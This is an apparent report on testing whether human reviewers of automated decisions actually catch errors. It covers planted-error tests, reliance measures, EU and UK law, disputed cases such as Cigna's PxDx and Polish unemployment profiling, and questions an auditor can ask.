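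Seeds can also show how working conditions affect detection. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, describes a study of seeded images at airport checkpoints in which detection fell after ten minutes when workload was high. With enough seeds, the benefits office could compare detection at the start and end of each officer's turn and use its own results to decide how long turns should last.

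### How many seeds to use

Suppose each of the ten officers reviews 60 files a day. That makes 3,000 files in a five-day week. If 2% are seeds, the office gets 60 results a week, and reviewing the seeds takes eight hours of staff time at eight minutes per file.

If the officers catch none of the 60, the true catch rate is very unlikely to be above 5% (3 / 60, using the rule for a clean sample of suppressed alerts). So one week is enough to show that a review is catching almost no errors.

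Showing that a review is good takes longer. If officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the office cannot tell whether they catch fewer than half of the errors or nearly three quarters. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%.

Scoring individual officers takes even longer. Each officer sees about six seeds a week, so she needs 17 weeks to see 100 and 34 to see 200. The office can assess the team every week, but it should be wary of ranking its officers even after six months. The airport's numbers are only a guide, because the reliability of the scores depends on how much the officers in a particular office differ.

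Adding seeds also raises the share of files with errors, from 4% to about 6% in this example. Airports do this to counter the low-prevalence effect. If the office runs a seeded test for only one month, its officers may do worse afterwards than they did during it, so continually adding a few seeds is safer than running an occasional audit.

### Objections to seeded tests

Some staff will object that the office is deceiving them. The office can meet much of this objection by announcing the tests, explaining their purpose, giving the approximate share of seeds and hiding only which files are seeds. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew the airport was monitoring them this way. Staff who discovered a secret programme might come to treat every strange file as a trick.

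Surveillance is the harder objection to answer, because the same data can serve as a performance record. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores are too low, and Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. In the benefits office, a manager who disciplined an officer for catching only 12 of 25 seeds would be punishing a result that was largely due to chance. Doing so would also give other officers a reason to reject anything suspicious, which would raise their scores but overturn more correct decisions.

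The office could report only team results to managers and show individual results only to the officer concerned. Managers would then not know if one officer was approving everything unread. A compromise is to let a trainer see individual scores once there are enough seeded errors, and to agree with staff beforehand that the scores will lead to coaching or a change in workload.

People may also learn to recognise the seeds. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 seeded images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for reasons such as the threat seeming to pass through another object or lying where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% when the threat lay on loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

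Unrealistic seeds seem to inflate scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images in a simulated task. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything else were easier to find, but those that seemed to pass through objects were not. Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. They could study only flaws that screeners had been able to point out, so the full effect may be larger.

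Officers can also recognize a seeded benefits file by other signs, such as every invented claimant having the same telephone number. The office can test for this by mixing seeds with real files that contain errors and asking a few officers to pick out the seeds. If the officers do better than chance, the office should make new seeds.

Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as seeds may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no seed. They therefore want airports to keep covert tests, which also cover hand searches. The benefits office could occasionally send an invented claim through the whole process to check that the payment continues when an officer rejects a decision.

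### Measuring whether people follow the right advice

Seeded errors show whether officers catch wrong decisions, but not whether the program's advice changed their minds. To measure that, the office has to record what an officer thinks before she sees the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did this. Recording this adds time to every case, so the office might do it only with a set of past cases.

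Suppose an officer decides 200 past claims alone and then sees the program's advice, which differs from her decision in 30 cases. In 20 of these the program is right, and she switches to its answer in 15. In the other ten she is right, and she keeps her answer in four. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures for such data:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which she switches to right advice after starting out wrong, here 15 of 20, or 75%.
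- *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she keeps her right answer against wrong advice, here 4 of 10, or 40%.

She therefore switched after 75% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, so she can tell the two apart only slightly. An older approach, used in ten of the studies, counts accepted wrong advice as over-reliance and rejected right advice as under-reliance, regardless of what the person thought beforehand. It would credit her with appropriate reliance whenever she and the program had independently reached the right answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a third approach, which uses odds ratios to measure how strongly the AI influences final decisions for better or worse.

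*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The officer's reliance is 70%, because she switched in 21 of 30 cases. The office can use this figure to separate how often she follows the program from how well she chooses when to follow it. If she had followed it in a random 70% of the cases, she would have been right in 17 on average. She was right in 19, so her choices had some value. But she would have been right in 20 if she had always followed the program, so she needs better information before her disagreement is worth much. The office can give more weight to errors that do more harm in the same comparison.

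A trust questionnaire cannot replace any of these tests. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. In the benefits office, an officer might rate her trust at six out of seven, and that may be reasonable for a program that is right 96% of the time. But her rating does not show whether she would notice the errors in the other 4%. Questions about her work are more useful for explaining a poor test result. She might say, for example, that she saw the problem in a file but expected her supervisor to overrule her.

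Most of the evidence for these measures comes from settings unlike an office. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis also find little agreement on which measures to use, so an office should keep the underlying counts so that it can calculate any of the measures later.

### A monitoring plan

The office needs a baseline before launch, a small regular test afterwards, and a new baseline whenever the program changes:

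| When | What to measure | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Errors by the program alone, the officers alone and both together on the same past cases; seeds caught out of 200; switching after right and wrong advice | Launch only if the review reduces harm and officers catch the agreed share of seeds |
| Every week | Seeds caught out of 60; experts' verdicts on the decisions that officers changed and on a small random sample of those they approved | Compare with the agreed minimum; turn new kinds of error into seeds |
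| Every week, as warning signs | Agreement, overrides and time per decision | Investigate sudden changes |
| After each model update | The tests from before launch, with fresh cases and seeds based on the new model's errors | Keep the old version until the new one passes |

The test after an update matters even if the new model is better, because review is more likely to do harm as a system improves. If the program's errors fell from 40 to 10 per 1,000 decisions and the officers' H and F stayed the same, the officers would correct three errors but change about 19 right decisions to wrong ones, raising the total from 10 errors to 26.

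The office should decide before launch what result would make it stop the program, because managers will find reasons to continue once it is saving money. Suppose the office requires officers to catch at least half of the seeds. If they catch 21 or fewer of 60 in a week, the whole 95% range lies below 50%, and the office should act. A team that catches exactly half in the long run would fail this test by bad luck about once in 70 weeks. If officers catch 25, the office cannot tell whether they meet the requirement, so it should add more seeds the following week. For errors that could leave someone homeless, the office should set a higher minimum and test for them separately.

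If officers fail the test, the office's next step depends on whether it would run the program without a reviewer. If the program's own error rate is acceptable, the office can keep it running while it redesigns the review. If officers are making more correct decisions wrong than wrong decisions correct, it can also require a second opinion before they change a decision. If the office approved the program only because it expected officers to catch the errors, it should suspend the program until they pass a new test. Before launch, it should arrange for enough trained staff to decide claims by hand for the several weeks this would take.

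## Judging whether oversight meets the law

The benefits office can find out whether its review works by planting errors and checking the officers' changes. A regulator or court, however, will ask whether the office set up the oversight that the law requires and whether a person really took part in the decision. The office may satisfy the law if its officers read every file carefully, even when they miss most of the errors. It may also break the law by using a very accurate program that nobody has the power to overrule.

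### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including programs that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. A benefits office in the EU would therefore be covered, even if an officer approved every decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". That view comes from the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not yet final. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

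*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out what the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, has to build. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
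- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

This list largely matches Gaube and colleagues' conditions for catching an error, but it does not mention time. The provider only has to help people stay aware of automation bias. That may not be enough, since flawed suggestions misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

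Article 26 requires the *deployer*, here the benefits office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system may present a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. If the office had counted on its officers to catch at least half of the errors, and they caught only 21 of 60 planted ones, it may well have such a reason.

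Splitting the duties this way leaves a gap, because each organisation controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider can display two dates of birth side by side, but the office controls the target of 60 files a day, and Article 26 leaves the office free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A regulator could argue that an officer without enough time lacks "the necessary support", but the article does not define the phrase. The office should therefore record how much time a proper check takes and show that its officers have it.

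The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. This reduces the risk that the second reviewer trusts the first. However, the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in these areas can lead to someone's arrest or removal.

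### When the duties begin

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law postponing them came into force on 27 July. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits decisions and recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

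The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether technical standards were ready. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the parts of the Act the standards cover. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council and Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal and chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late. It adds that a system falls fully under the high-risk rules if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. An office that buys a program before December 2027 and later replaces its model could therefore take on new duties.

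There is still little official guidance on oversight. The Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*. It refers to the 2024 version of the Act, so readers have to check its dates against the new ones.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

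A second EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

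Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token review does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the article in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. On that view, nobody would have had to explain the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA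 had calculated it.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or continue a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If a benefits office buys its proposals from an outside company and its officers nearly always follow them, the company's output may also count as the decision.

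"Draws strongly" is hard to measure, though. If 99 in 100 proposals are right, even careful officers will follow nearly all of them. A court could look at what happened to people with similar scores but different circumstances, or at what the officers did when the proposal was wrong. The office can show what its officers did with wrong proposals if it has tested its review with known errors.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

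The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person).

The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes them as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions, but it must give people information about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so an organisation has less freedom to automate decisions on disability benefits than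 to automate a check that only compares income with payroll records.

In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the charity Public Law Project objected that the change would take away people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where the decision uses sensitive data. With Parliament's approval, a minister can also declare by regulation that a certain kind of review does or does not count as meaningful. This could make the law clearer for organisations, but could also allow a weak review to count.

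The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who approves every file unread has had that opportunity, so her oversight would pass this test. It should fail the general test, because she contributed nothing to the decisions.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent. It adds that under UK law, review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and an organisation may also have to provide it as a safeguard. Organisations therefore have an incentive to claim that their staff are meaningfully involved, because they can then avoid the safeguards for automated decisions. If the claim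 is false, the people affected get neither a real review nor those safeguards.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many had described their tools as decision support. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the finding suggests that an auditor should not accept an organisation's own description of its process.

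The ICO opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Regulations described in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the final guidance was expected later in 2026, before the code.

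The UK test applies to "the taking of the decision", so on a literal reading an organisation must pass it for each decision. If an officer reads the first 30 files of the day and approves the other 30 unread, half of her decisions may be solely automated, even though her training and authority were the same for all 60. An annual certificate of competence would not reveal this.

### Three disputed cases

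Accusations that oversight is nominal usually rest on how quickly reviewers worked or how rarely they changed the result. In three well-known cases, the accused organisation has disputed what its reviewers were doing or were meant to do.

The US health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to check whether the tests and treatments on a claim were ones that Cigna covered for the diagnosis given. If a claim failed this check, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them. It said that the program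 speeds up payment for routine procedures and does not deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors cannot have examined most of these claims. They may still have examined a few, since a doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in 100 and no time on the rest would have the same average. The figure also does not show how many denials were wrong. If the list of covered treatments was sound, a mismatch may often have been enough to justify a denial. To measure how many were wrong, independent doctors would have to judge a random sample of the denials using the full files. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor substitute, because many patients pay a small bill instead of appealing.

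**Israeli military targeting.** For +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The officers said the check mostly confirmed that the target was a man, even though the military knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

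The 20 seconds come from one anonymous officer's account, and no published log confirms them. Even if he described his own work accurately, other analysts may have studied the same targets before or after him. If nobody did, the check could hardly have worked, because confirming that a target is a man would exclude women marked by mistake but miss every man wrongly marked as a militant. The military could best answer the accusation with records of what analysts examined for each target and how many targets they rejected. The AI Act would not require such records, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

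From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. The ministry responsible had presented the program as an advisory tool and said the clerk made the final decision. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that clerks changed fewer than one in 100 profiles. Researchers attributed the low figure partly to lack of time and to clerks' fear of repercussions from their supervisors.

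The low rate of changes does not prove that the clerks failed to check, because clerks who agreed with an accurate program would also have changed few profiles. But it does limit how many errors they could have corrected. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, clerks who changed fewer than 1% could have corrected a fifth of the errors at most. The clerks also interviewed people and entered their answers, so they could have influenced a profile before the program calculated it, and a count of changed results would not include that. The government abolished the scheme in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected to how the rules on personal data had been made. The ruling did not settle whether the clerks had really reviewed the profiles.

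### The case against requiring human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that the problem behind these disputes goes deeper than a lack of strict rules for reviewers. He examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that a person can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably, so the policies provide little protection.

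Green also argues that they do harm. A government agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can promise that a person will have the final say, which makes the algorithm look safer than it is and spares the agency from having to defend it. If the algorithm makes a serious mistake, the agency can blame the person who approved the decision. On this view, the benefits office might never have bought a program that merges different people's records if it could not have promised that its officers would have the final say.

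He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review the plan, and the agency would need democratic approval before going ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a promising alternative to the Act's approach.

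Green's first argument is strongest when a person has to spot rare errors among hundreds of routine outputs. Anthropic's testers mostly failed at this. The argument is weaker when reviewers can examine the evidence themselves, which worked well in the Swedish screening trial. So the evidence does not support a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, and a law that treats both kinds of review alike is hard to defend.

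### Requiring proof that oversight works

One reply is to keep the requirement for human oversight but make organisations prove that theirs has an effect. Green wants something similar, but he would demand the evidence before an agency adopts the system. The AI Act could already support this, since Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively". If a regulator judged effectiveness by the harm prevented, as Gaube and colleagues do, a provider would need test results as well as a stop button. But the article mostly lists what people must be *enabled* to do, so a provider could argue that it has complied once those people have the information and the controls.

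Testing oversight also costs money, and is harder for small organisations. The benefits office can plant 60 errors a week because it has ten officers and thousands of files. A charity with one caseworker and 20 files a week would need years to collect 200 results, and might never learn how often the caseworker catches a rare but disastrous error. A regulator could ask small organisations to rely on their provider's tests with similar users, and to check locally only that reviewers have enough time and that their rejections take effect.

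### People as a route for objections

Another reply is that people have reasons to want human review even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. A claimant whose payment has stopped may need a reviewer who will listen to facts the program never had, such as that the person working at a factory is someone else with her name. She may also want the reviewer to explain the decision and be able to change it.

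Reviewing objections is easier than reviewing every output, because people who have suffered a mistake are more likely to object. In a hypothetical example, an office stops 1,000 payments, ten of them wrongly. If half of the people wronged object and 5% of the others do, the office receives about 55 objections, of which five are justified. About one in 11 of these files contains an error, compared with one in 100 of all the stopped payments, and the claimant has usually said where to look. The higher error rate avoids much of the low-prevalence problem.

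But the other five people never object. They may not know that a program was involved, or may be too ill or busy to write. Objections also come after the payment has stopped, so they can't prevent harm that happens within days, such as a missed rent payment. A right to object therefore works best alongside a check before payments stop, or a rule that payments continue until the office has answered the objection.

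### Responsibility and the moral crumple zone

People may also want a human to answer for a serious decision, but the nearest operator can end up blamed for a failure she had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

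One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused on them. Elish points to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when they needed that practice.

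The benefits officer is in a similar position if her name appears on every decision while her manager sets a target that leaves no time to check. Making her responsible gives the claimant someone to blame, but it won't improve the next decision. She may not even be morally responsible by the standard of Sterz and colleagues. The manager who set the target and the official who bought the program had more control over the error rate. An organisation that wants a person to answer for its decisions should name one of them, and hold the officer responsible only for what she could reasonably have seen and changed.

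### What an auditor should ask

Organisations often have a policy that describes their oversight but little evidence that anyone follows it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who is assigned to review, but an auditor also needs to know what that person did with particular files.

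| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why does the organisation think the system is or is not high-risk, and its decisions are or are not solely automated? | A signed note on the system's purpose and on how staff use its output, with a date for the next review |
| Can the reviewer reject an output or stop the system without permission? | Her access rights in the software, and a log of past rejections and pauses with what followed |
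| Does she have time to check? | Files per day, time per file, and how a rejection affects her target |
| Could she have seen the error? | A copy of the screen as it looked on the day of the decision |
| Does she catch errors? | Raw counts of planted errors caught and missed, by type |
| Does the review do more good than harm? | Independent experts' verdicts on the decisions that reviewers changed |
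| What happens when someone objects? | Number of objections, time to a reply, who decided, and how many decisions changed |
| What result would make the organisation suspend the system? | A limit agreed before launch, and minutes of what managers did when results crossed it |
| Who answers for a wrong decision? | The name of a manager with power over the system, and past investigation reports |

If every investigation in the last record ends by reminding staff to be more careful, the organisation is probably using its reviewers as a moral crumple zone, blaming them for failures they had little control over.

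Some of these records may be gone when the auditor arrives. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months (about 26 weeks), unless other laws provide otherwise. But each officer in the benefits office needs 34 weeks to see 200 planted errors, so if the office deletes its logs after six months, it will lose an officer's early results before it has enough to assess her. The office should keep the test counts for longer and delete claimants' personal details, which it no longer needs for this purpose.

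An auditor should also choose the sample herself, because an organisation will naturally present the files that make its review look best. She could take 20 approved and 20 rejected proposals at random from the raw log and trace each one to the claimant's bank account. She can check whether the officer opened the payroll entries before approving a proposal, and whether the payment continued after a rejection. If the payment stopped despite the rejection, the officers have no real power to prevent a wrong decision, and the office has to fix that before it spends more on training them.
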